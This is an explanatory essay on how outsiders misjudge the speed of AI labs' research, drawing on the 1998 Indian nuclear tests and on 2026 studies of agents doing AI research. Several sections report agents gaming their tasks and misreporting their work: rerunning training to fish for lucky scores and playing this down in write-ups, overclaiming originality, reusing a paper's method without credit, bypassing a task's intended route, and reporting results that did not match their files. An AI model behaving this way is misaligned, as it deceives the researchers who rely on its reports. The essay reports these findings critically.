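# Mirror-Imaging in Outside Judgements of How Fast AI Labs Do Research

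## What mirror-imaging is, and how AI research is normally done

Mirror-imaging is an intelligence analyst's term for assuming that the people under study will behave as the analyst would in their place. The usual reference is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a set of articles that Richards Heuer wrote for internal use at the CIA between 1978 and 1986 and that the agency later published as a book. Heuer described mirror-imaging as a way of filling gaps, in which analysts who do not know how the other side thinks assume that it will do what the United States would do in similar circumstances. A sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government" is mirror-imaging in his sense.

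Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others now use AI systems to do part of the research that produces the next AI system, but forecasters, regulators and journalists see little of that work and have to fill the gaps with assumptions. Someone who has managed a software team may assume that the companies still move at roughly the speed of such a team with better tools (the human-pace picture). Someone else may hold the frictionless picture, in which research is barely slowed, once AI does it, by the need for people, checking or compute, the processing power that trains models and runs experiments.

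Heuer accepted that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing but mirror-imaging to go on, and he advised putting little confidence in the result. Accusing someone of mirror-imaging is therefore a criticism of the grounds for their belief, which may still be true. Heuer's cautionary example is from 1977, when American agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, dismissed the evidence on the grounds that South Africa had no enemy against which it could usefully drop a bomb.

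### The Indian tests of May 1998

The best-known case came later. India had exploded only one nuclear device, in 1974. In late 1995 American agencies picked up signs of test preparations at Pokhran, a desert site, although the satellite photographs were "as clear as mud", a phrase Burr (2013) quotes from the declassified record. Washington protested and India held off. In early 1998 the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) campaigned on a manifesto that promised to add nuclear weapons to India's arsenal, and after the election it led a coalition government.

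In April 1998, American officials told India's new government that they objected to nuclear testing. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a briefing for Congress, reports that the Indian side indicated it planned nothing hasty and was reviewing its security policy as a whole. CIA analysts wrote on 13 April that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. India had backed down from a test in 1995, and *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (Richelson 2006), which lists and summarises the relevant documents, suggests that this may have helped persuade American analysts that it would not test this time either. India tested on 11 and 13 May. Only a small circle of officials and ministers had known of the plan, and the preparations avoided activity that satellites would easily detect.

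George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, asked a retired admiral, David Jeremiah, to report within ten days on what had gone wrong. Jeremiah gave his findings to the press on 2 June. He said that intelligence staff and policymakers alike had assumed everybody else would "work like we work". They treated the BJP's manifesto like a Western party's platform, as the sort of promise that politicians quietly drop once in office. They also could not see why a government would give up economic benefits to carry out a test. Jeremiah thought the party's history suggested otherwise, because its last spell in power had lasted thirteen days and it meant to move quickly this time.

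Heuer compared the Indian case with five surprise attacks that the scholar Abraham Ben-Zvi had analysed. In all five, specific reports of preparations conflicted with a broad assumption about what the enemy would want, and the assumption prevailed. In India's case, the assumption was that fear of American sanctions would stop the new government from testing.

Jeremiah's recommendations covered intelligence collection, staffing and organisation, and some dealt with the mindset itself. He wanted the agencies to consult outside experts systematically, including people who had spent years in the country concerned, and to bring in specialists in analysis itself whenever a country went through a major change such as the BJP's victory. He also wanted contrarians who would take the same evidence, reach a different conclusion and then test that conclusion against whatever else was known. Heuer similarly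 recommended devil's advocates, and described a CIA office that sent its papers to three good analysts from other branches who had no special knowledge of the subject and so did not share the authors' assumptions. He also devised a formal method for weighing competing hypotheses. Best expected such measures to help somewhat but not to eliminate the mindsets.

Mirror-imaging does not fully explain the surprise. When a reporter asked how much of it was an American failure and how much was India's success at keeping a secret, Jeremiah answered "about equal". DNA India later reported that Richelson divided the blame in much the same way. The agencies also had only one analyst regularly on the task. Jeremiah's review put ten on it for five days, and even they pieced the signs together only with hindsight. An outsider who misjudges an AI lab may likewise have lacked the facts rather than projected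 their own assumptions onto it.

Expertise gives little protection against mirror-imaging. Bruce (2016), in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*, reprinted an essay in which Davis, who had spent half a century at the CIA as an analyst and teacher, called mirror-imaging the "rationality or coherence bias". The analysts who misread Khrushchev before the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had studied Soviet leaders for years, but they still filled the gaps in their knowledge with what would have made sense to an American-trained rationalist. Davis thought experts could do worse than novices at judging unprecedented events, because they had more to unlearn. If he was right, a veteran of AI research as it stood in 2022 has no special protection against the bias when judging a lab in 2026.

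All of these writers were writing about governments, so using the term for judgements about AI labs extends it. They asked what another state would decide to do, whereas the question about a lab is mostly how fast work gets done, which depends on process as much as on intentions. Outside observers are also closer to the labs, since some have worked at one and many use the same tools. Company announcements are only a partial counterpart to the BJP's manifesto, because a company can use them to attract investors and staff. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes, for example, that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and an outsider may have a good reason to discount that forecast. The part of the idea that still applies is that people fill gaps in their knowledge with a familiar pattern.

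### How a lab does research

The familiar pattern here is how people have done AI research so far. Chan and colleagues divide it into four activities. Researchers first come up with ideas and choose which to pursue. They might suspect, for instance, that a different mix of training data would make a model better at long calculations. Next they design an experiment, which means writing and debugging code, collecting data and choosing a benchmark, a standard set of test problems. Then they run it, either by starting a single program or by spreading jobs over many machines and watching for failures. The largest training runs are delicate, and staff step in during them, often relying on rules of thumb. Finally the researchers analyse the results, which leads them to the next idea.

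A finding must pass two more steps to reach a product. In review, colleagues check the code before merging it into the shared codebase, and someone judges whether the result is solid enough to build on. In release, the company tests a finished model for safety and performance and makes it available to customers. A model that a lab uses itself but has not released is called an internal model. A lab can use an internal model for weeks or months before releasing it, or never release it.

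These steps take very unequal amounts of time. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers how they worked. They considered forming hypotheses and planning very important, but these seemed to take up fairly little of a project. Coding and debugging took far longer, even for senior people who also managed others. One researcher had spent at least a month writing variants of a single model component. Another raised a problem with reviewing results. If an AI system reports that a method failed, the researcher has to work out whether the method is bad or the system made a mistake. The interviews took place when AI could do much less of the coding than it does now, so they describe how humans did the work better than how it is done today.

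Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, have since broken the work down much further. Their *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks in six categories. The list is modelled on O*NET, the catalogue that economists use to describe American jobs, whose entries for computer scientists are too vague to be of use here. Each task is rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does it from start to finish with little or no human involvement). The researchers warn that future AI systems might make progress by routes that do not resemble human research, and that a list drawn from human workflows would then miss what mattered.

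An outsider can unknowingly carry over four assumptions from human research. The first is about a team's pace. People work a limited day on a few projects at a time, whereas copies of an AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor) can work in parallel and around the clock as long as there is compute to run them. The second is about the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole process. Owen's interviewees would have said it was coding. If agents do most of the coding, another step becomes the bottleneck, and an observer who still focuses on coding will overestimate or underestimate how much time the lab has saved.

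Outsiders may also assume that a lab reviews its agents' code the way an ordinary software team does, with a colleague reading every change, which can take hours or days. The lab might do that, or it might have another AI system read the changes first, or let some through unread. Chan and colleagues point out that automated researchers would also produce more experiments, code and decisions to review, so the queue could lengthen even as each review gets faster.

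The last habit is publishing results, which academic groups do because their careers depend on it. Outsiders who date a lab's progress by its papers and product launches assume that the lab also shows its work soon after doing it, but a company with rivals has reasons to wait. Researchers may also write less down inside the lab as AI systems do more of the work. Epoch AI gives the example of memos summarising an experiment's main findings, which human colleagues need but AI systems might not, if they have other ways of sharing results with one another.

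### The idealised machine

Picturing a lab without friction can also be a projection, even though it no longer treats the lab as an office full of people. The observer still lacks knowledge of the lab, and now fills the gap with an imagined machine that never waits for a chip, misreads an instruction or needs its work checked. This picture is older than any system that could do research. I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites him as an early example in a long line of scenarios in which AI development quickly becomes fully automatic.

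This fits Davis's wording, in which the analyst supplies whatever makes the story coherent, better than Heuer's. Strictly, it is not mirror-imaging as Heuer defined it, because nobody assumes that the lab behaves as they do. A more everyday version fits Heuer's definition exactly. Someone who has watched a coding agent finish an afternoon's work in five minutes, on a small program with no shared machines and nobody to approve the result, may assume that work goes the same way inside a company with thousands of staff. Chan and colleagues think at least some speed-up is plausible, but say that limited compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could reduce it.

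### Automation share, uplift and acceleration

Much of the argument about labs' speed goes wrong because people confuse three quantities. Automation share is the fraction of research work that AI does. Uplift is how much more a person or team gets done with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much more a lab's AI capabilities improve per calendar year than they did before.

Suppose a team's research cycle takes ten weeks. Staff spend six weeks writing and debugging code, and the experiment then runs for four weeks on a fixed number of chips. Agents then start writing 90% of the lines of code, which is the automation share, and the coding phase shrinks to two weeks, a threefold uplift on coding. The whole cycle now takes six weeks, so the team completes about 1.7 times as many cycles in a year.

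Suppose further that the lab's models used to gain 12 points a year on a capabilities index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Half of the gain came from this sort of research and half from buying more compute. If each cycle adds as much as before, the gain from research rises from 6 points to 10, while the gain from compute stays at 6. The yearly gain rises from 12 points to 16, or 1.33 times as much. The numbers are invented, but somebody could truthfully describe this lab with "90%", "three times" or "a third faster", and a listener who heard only the first would picture a very different lab.

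Uplift needs particular care because people change what they do once AI makes some tasks easy. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes uplift on old tasks (the typical working day before AI), uplift in the value of what people produce, and uplift on new tasks (the typical day afterwards). Its researchers expect the first to be the smallest and the last the largest. For example, a researcher who used to make two charts a day by hand and now has an agent draw twenty shows an enormous uplift on charts, but most of the extra eighteen may be worth very little.

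The volume of output is an even less direct measure of research speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was no worse and no wordier than the old, and calculated that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. That is a large gain, but much smaller than the increase in code. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

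The figure shrinks again when uplift in staff labour is converted into acceleration of AI progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post about the effect of an Anthropic model called Claude Mythos, gives a best guess that a fourfold speed-up of staff labour would make AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. One would expect progress to speed up less than labour wherever it also depends on other things.

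A lab's pace can change before the lab automates everything. In its review of the AI research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it became fully automatic. In the invented lab above, models improved a third faster even though people still chose every idea and judged every result.

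## The case that AI labs still move at the pace of their people

Those who think AI labs still move at a human pace argue that staff make the main decisions. Staff choose the problem, judge whether a result is real and decide which ideas deserve an expensive training run. In between, agents do well-specified tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or repeating a test with new settings. These tasks now go faster, but a project still waits for somebody to decide what to try next and whether the last attempt worked. Companies also need time to reorganise around a new tool. The writers who defend versions of this view all accept that AI helps researchers, but they doubt that the help will compound into runaway progress, and some doubt that it has sped up the labs at all.

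### Diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, makes the most detailed case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). He grants that AI already outperforms people at some narrow tasks and helps to improve itself. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, and that each gain in capability costs more than the last because ideas get harder to find. Labs have kept up their pace by spending exponentially more, and Naam suspects they may need better AI just to maintain it. He sees no sign that progress is speeding up. He estimates from the best current data that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

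A simplified calculation illustrates that estimate. The loop's strength here is the further improvement that each point of improvement produces by speeding up research. At a strength of 1, each gain produces another of the same size, so the loop just sustains itself. A loop that would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. If people raise their models' score by 10 points, the better models then add 1 to 2 points, those add another 0.1 to 0.4, and the total gain levels off at about 11 to 12.5 points. Naam's own chart of the loop uses a fuller economic model from the Elasticity Institute.

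In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents. Many forecasts build on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that a model can complete half the time (or, in a stricter version, 80% of the time). Some of these forecasts predict that by next year AI will complete tasks that take people years. Naam reports that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, would predict. He thinks this is because a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of actual work.

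The comparison is a good reason to distrust forecasts that apply benchmark horizons directly to a lab, but it is weaker evidence about the lab's speed. A horizon measures the length of the jobs that staff can hand to an AI with a given chance of success, and a company that hands over thousands of two-hour jobs may get through a lot of research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam accepts that many agents working in parallel solve many problems faster, but says that the gains shrink quickly on harder problems.

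Others share Naam's argument about costs but not all of his conclusions. Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, also covers Luis Garicano and Alex Imas in a survey of the debate, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They find that AI progress has accelerated, which Naam does not see, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, borrows the "complexity brake" from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who thought that every advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Lambert expects this brake to offset much of what labs gain as models improve at each narrow task involved in building a leading model.

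### Slow organisations and missing ideas

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy only as fast as people and institutions can change. They compare it with electricity, which did little for factories until owners had spent decades rearranging buildings and jobs around it.

That argument fits hospitals and banks better than AI labs, which build the tool themselves, employ people who are keen to use it and can change their routines without waiting for a regulator. If labs also absorb AI slowly, the reason probably lies in the research itself. Narayanan and Kapoor have since helped to test whether agents can do research at all, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team discloses that some of its core members are known for thinking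 imminent runaway self-improvement unlikely.

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a post on how much of its code Claude now writes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the idea that bigger neural networks are enough, replied in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the company had shown faster coding "entirely under human control". He accepts that AI is a useful coding tool, but thinks that matching everything people can do will take the right new ideas, which the labs lack, rather than better-optimised code. He credits recent gains to the conventional software that companies wrap around their models, and says that pure deep learning has largely hit a wall.

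Naam would not go that far, since he expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology has. He thinks the problem is that each new idea takes more effort to find, whatever its kind, while Marcus thinks the field is pursuing the wrong kind. Neither argument depends on organisations being slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor's does. Marcus's remark about human control concerns who directs the work, and a lab can stay under human direction while its staff get twice as much done.

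### Agents given a whole research project

If people still supply the judgement, agents that run a project alone should do badly. Several groups tried this in 2026, and the agents did badly, though for different reasons.

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a training technique as good as one that people invented. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) for the comparison, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each (one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one chip) and asked for a new post-training technique that beat a strong existing baseline. Post-training techniques improve a model that has finished its basic training. The agents had no internet access, and neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

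Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains from outside the rules of the task, the figure fell to 15%. Sol seems to have achieved even that by copying earlier methods.

Both agents also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by luck. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups claimed more originality for the methods than the agents' own reasoning supported. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate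 cheating and how much was confusion, but conclude that a person would have to check all of the work.

Newer models did better but still didn't solve the task. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably met the SDPO paper in training. Astra reached the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning its source. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text. The agents therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one. This is only one task, though, and it compares the agents with a human success. Many human attempts to beat a strong baseline also fail, and those go unpublished.

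Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement more directly. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so that no agent could look up the findings. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute supplied the question of how the personas that language models take on are structured and how far people can control them. A group at the University of Toronto asked for a detector to accompany a type of model that makes predictions from tables of data. The detector should flag new data that no longer resemble the data the model is working from.

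For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, and $3,000 of model usage, rented chips and the open web. The original papers' authors then graded its work as conference submissions. They rejected both of the agent's papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

The agents did all of the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and getting rented machines working again after repeated crashes. Of eleven colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand, nine had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The agents' opening hypotheses were also sensible and resembled the authors' own early attempts. The work went wrong after the first tests gave disappointing results. The personas agent had set aside 42 hours to explore the question but settled on a method after five. The detector agent dropped six approaches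 within fourteen hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

Viet Nguyen, who graded the detector paper, objected that a few failed attempts cannot show that nothing would work. David Africa, who graded the personas paper, called its experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Both graders found the writing very hard to follow. Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agents were still working, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their usage budgets unspent.

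Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own coding tool, to check that the earlier failure was not due to the model or its software. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. It found a real dataset, whereas the earlier agent had relied mainly on artificial ones, but its paper again contained no new contribution.

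The graders were not neutral. They knew an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation. The automated reviewer that the agents consulted most had no such stake and never accepted a draft either, but it might reject any draft. Two questions are also a small sample.

A cheaper and much larger experiment suggests that the weakness is not limited to those questions. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simple set-up called ResearchArena to have three coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, write 117 papers on thirteen computer science topics. An automated reviewer that read only the manuscripts gave Claude's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave a typical human submission to a 2025 conference. But it scored the accepted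 human papers only a quarter of a point above the rejected ones, so a good score from it is weak evidence of quality.

Scores fell for all three agents once reviewers could inspect the code and logs. Zhang and colleagues then checked every paper against its files. The reported results or settings did not match the files in 77% of Kimi's papers, 31% of Claude's and 5% of GPT-5.4's. GPT-5.4's rate was low partly because it planned the fewest experiments, and 41% of its papers rested on too little evidence. None of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. GPT-5.4's average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it repeated the eight heavier topics on better hardware. However, these results cover only quick, barely supervised research by models that the labs have since replaced. Each paper cost about $9 and typically took an agent between four and thirteen hours.

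### From failed projects to slow labs

These experiments tested whether an agent can replace a whole team, not how fast a lab works, and a lab can speed up long before agents can replace its teams. Coding and debugging were the slow part for Owen's interviewees. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents did all of the engineering but failed at deciding what the results meant and what to do next. A person who made those decisions and left the engineering to agents might finish a project much sooner, even though the work the agents did alone was rejected.

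The standard for judging AI research also comes from human research. A conference paper needs a new idea, a defence against critics and a readable argument within a length limit. Both Opus papers exceeded that limit, which alone would have ruled them out. A lab that wants a better model may only need a training recipe that scores higher. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of the work at leading labs is open-ended and how much is aimed at raising a well-defined score. They cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at work with a clear score, such as making a small language model train faster. If labs get most of their gains from such work, using rejected papers to infer that labs are slow is mirror-imaging in Heuer's sense, because it assumes that a company advances as an academic group does.

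Outsiders may also be testing weaker tools than the labs use. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues left it out of their main experiment. Owen and Bye did use Fable 5, and if the limits applied in their test, its failure there understates what Anthropic's own researchers can do with an unrestricted model.

Owen and Bye, who defend the human-pace picture, reply that unreliable reports use up the time that agents save, because somebody has to check which results are real. How long that takes depends on the work. A faster training program is easy to confirm by running it, but it took an expert to refute a claim that no detector can exist.

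Kirgis and colleagues argue that open-ended research matters because forecasts of explosive progress often imagine researchers handing over entire projects. They add that Anthropic cites Claude's rising success in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement. Both points are fair responses to those forecasts and that claim, but they do not address a lab that keeps its researchers in charge and gives each of them a dozen agents.

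Naam can accept nearly all of the objection, because he expects rising costs to offset whatever time the agents save, leaving the lab with uplift but no acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly thinks that AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration.

This is the most defensible version of the human-pace picture, and data can refute it. Much of Naam's essay is about whether progress will run away, which is a separate question. A lab could double its pace and stay there for years without coming near an explosion, so a weak feedback loop does not show that the lab still moves at its old speed. His observation that progress has not accelerated does bear on current pace, but he made it in September 2026, before METR published its study of Anthropic. Dean Ball's *Iron Makes Iron*,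 in Hyperdimensional, quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate. Naam's later comparison of forecasts with real work uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which he says has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

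## The case that AI has already changed the pace

Marcus was objecting to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post in which Anthropic claims to have seen its own research speed up. The post divides the building of a leading model into engineering (writing code, running the machines, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting them). According to Anthropic, Claude can now work out how to reach an engineering goal that a person gives it, and it carries out well-specified experiments at least as well as skilled people do. Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue, but maintains that the lab moves much faster than it used to.

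On this view, outsiders are wrong to picture an office full of researchers, because agents work in parallel and through the night. In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the incident. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says such a job normally takes two to three days.

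Lab staff also work with models that the public has not seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stressed this in November 2026 when he reviewed METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. He grants that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. If so, an outsider who follows product launches would see older models and slower progress than the lab's staff see.

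The third part of the case is that each model helps to build the next, so the gains should compound. Anthropic's chief executive made this claim in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build its successors. He was arguing that companies should slow down, which makes the claim look less like advertising, although a reputation for building something so powerful could also help a company commercially. The passage gives no new measurements and relies on accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published. His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their successors without people, so he evidently thinks the labs have not reached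 that point.

Anthropic answers the objection that people still supply the ideas. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at that. Even if Claude never learns to pick good problems, a researcher who hands over everything else can steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that the lab has sped up, but it does not imply "compounding acceleration", as Anthropic says it does. Handing over the routine work raises a lab's speed once. For the speed to keep rising, each new model would have to take over more of the work or do it better.

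### Experiments with a fixed goal

Anthropic's evidence is strongest on tasks with a predefined measure of success. The company gives each new Claude model the same test. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that nobody should expect the same gain on a real training run.

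A more ambitious experiment gave agents a research problem with a clear score but no known solution. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and researchers study this on a small scale by having a small, weak model teach a larger one. The teacher's labels contain mistakes, and the goal is for the larger model to perform as well as it would have with correct labels. A score of 0 means it does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it reaches that goal.

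In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two of them had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. They then set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on the problem. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and posted their findings to a shared forum. They reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

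The nine agents worked a total of 800 hours. Two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112. The agents therefore put in about seven times as many hours in less calendar time, as expected from the argument about parallel, round-the-clock work. Their higher score thus partly reflects more effort.

The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The two researchers tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the work, acknowledges that the team chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because it has a single objective measure of success.

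The results also generalised poorly. The best method scored 0.94 on a new set of maths problems but 0.47 on coding problems. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths and made the coding results worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their adaptation was too crude. Still, the method did not work on the models that the lab is building, which it would have to do to speed up the lab.

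Some of the agents cheated. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and had the larger model choose that answer. Another ran pieces of code when the task was to predict whether they worked. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement in choosing them, and that the bottleneck could then move from having ideas to checking results.

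### Choosing the next step

Kirgis and colleagues' agents went wrong when early tests disappointed and they had to choose the next step. Anthropic has tested a small part of that skill. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. Various Claude models saw the work up to each of these moments and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

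The judge preferred the proposals of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of roughly eight points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

Anthropic says it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% does not show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, which is also some reassurance that the judge does not simply favour other copies of Claude. Anthropic treats the test as a way to compare models over time, and as an early sign that they are getting better at the small decisions in day-to-day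 research. In every case, a person had already chosen the problem.

### The automated researchers of August 2026

A larger study tested whether the April result held beyond a single problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small, publicly available models. These included lying under pressure and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistaken belief.

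Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterwards. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, received scores on three to five benchmarks and started again. The researchers hid one more benchmark from the agents. For all ten behaviours, the model trained with the agents' top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

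For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the behaviours. On all seven, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

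Chen and colleagues do not regard this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which is most of what the agents did. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck pushed it up. The human researchers may not have been the strongest in the field, and staff at a leading lab would have had more time and better reasons to try hard.

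Chen and colleagues started 30 agent runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. The agents were not especially original, though. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed the same published approach. They could do without a human idea partly because the literature already contained good ones, which is less likely at the edge of what a lab knows.

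Their methods also made the target models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The study's safeguard against lost abilities missed these declines because it could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. A lab would have to find and repair such damage before using the method in a product.

The study's final trial, on one of Anthropic's own models, comes closest to showing one model helping to build the next. Claude Sonnet 5 was given an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and had to correct all ten behaviours together. The early version had already had some training on good behaviour, and Sonnet 5 could change it only by writing more training examples. In around 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and reached 65% on an automated audit. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's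 full programme of such training. These scores compare quality and don't measure how much time the agent saved.

All these studies concerned alignment research, the work of making models do what people intend, whereas the argument about labs' speed is mostly about making models more capable. This difference may strengthen the case that the pace has changed. Anthropic notes that alignment research often involves vaguer problems than capabilities research, and Chen and colleagues expect capability to improve faster than alignment because feedback on it is easier to get. If agents can make progress on alignment problems that come with a score, they can probably do so on the many capability problems that have one.

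Half-hour training runs let Chen and colleagues' agents try hundreds of ideas, but the agents may not keep up that speed on harder problems. Some faults appear only after a model has been working for days, and an agent that must wait days for each result cannot try hundreds of ideas.

### The software feedback argument

In the experiments, agents still work on problems set by people. The strongest form of the case concerns a lab in which AI does all of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set it out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask what would happen if such a lab never received another chip.

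They argue that once AI systems can do every part of AI research, a lab could run far more of them than there are leading human researchers, perhaps by several factors of ten. Progress would therefore be much faster than today from the start. Some of the improvements would make AI software more efficient, so the same chips could run more or better automated researchers, which would then find further improvements.

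Diminishing returns, which Naam also stresses, work against this. The outcome depends on how much extra research each doubling of efficiency requires. Suppose a lab has done 100 units of research, now does 10 a month, and must increase its total by half each time it doubles the efficiency of its software. It needs 50 more units for the first doubling, which take five months. It can then run twice as many AI researchers, who do 20 units a month. The next doubling needs 75 units and takes under four months, and the one after that takes under three.

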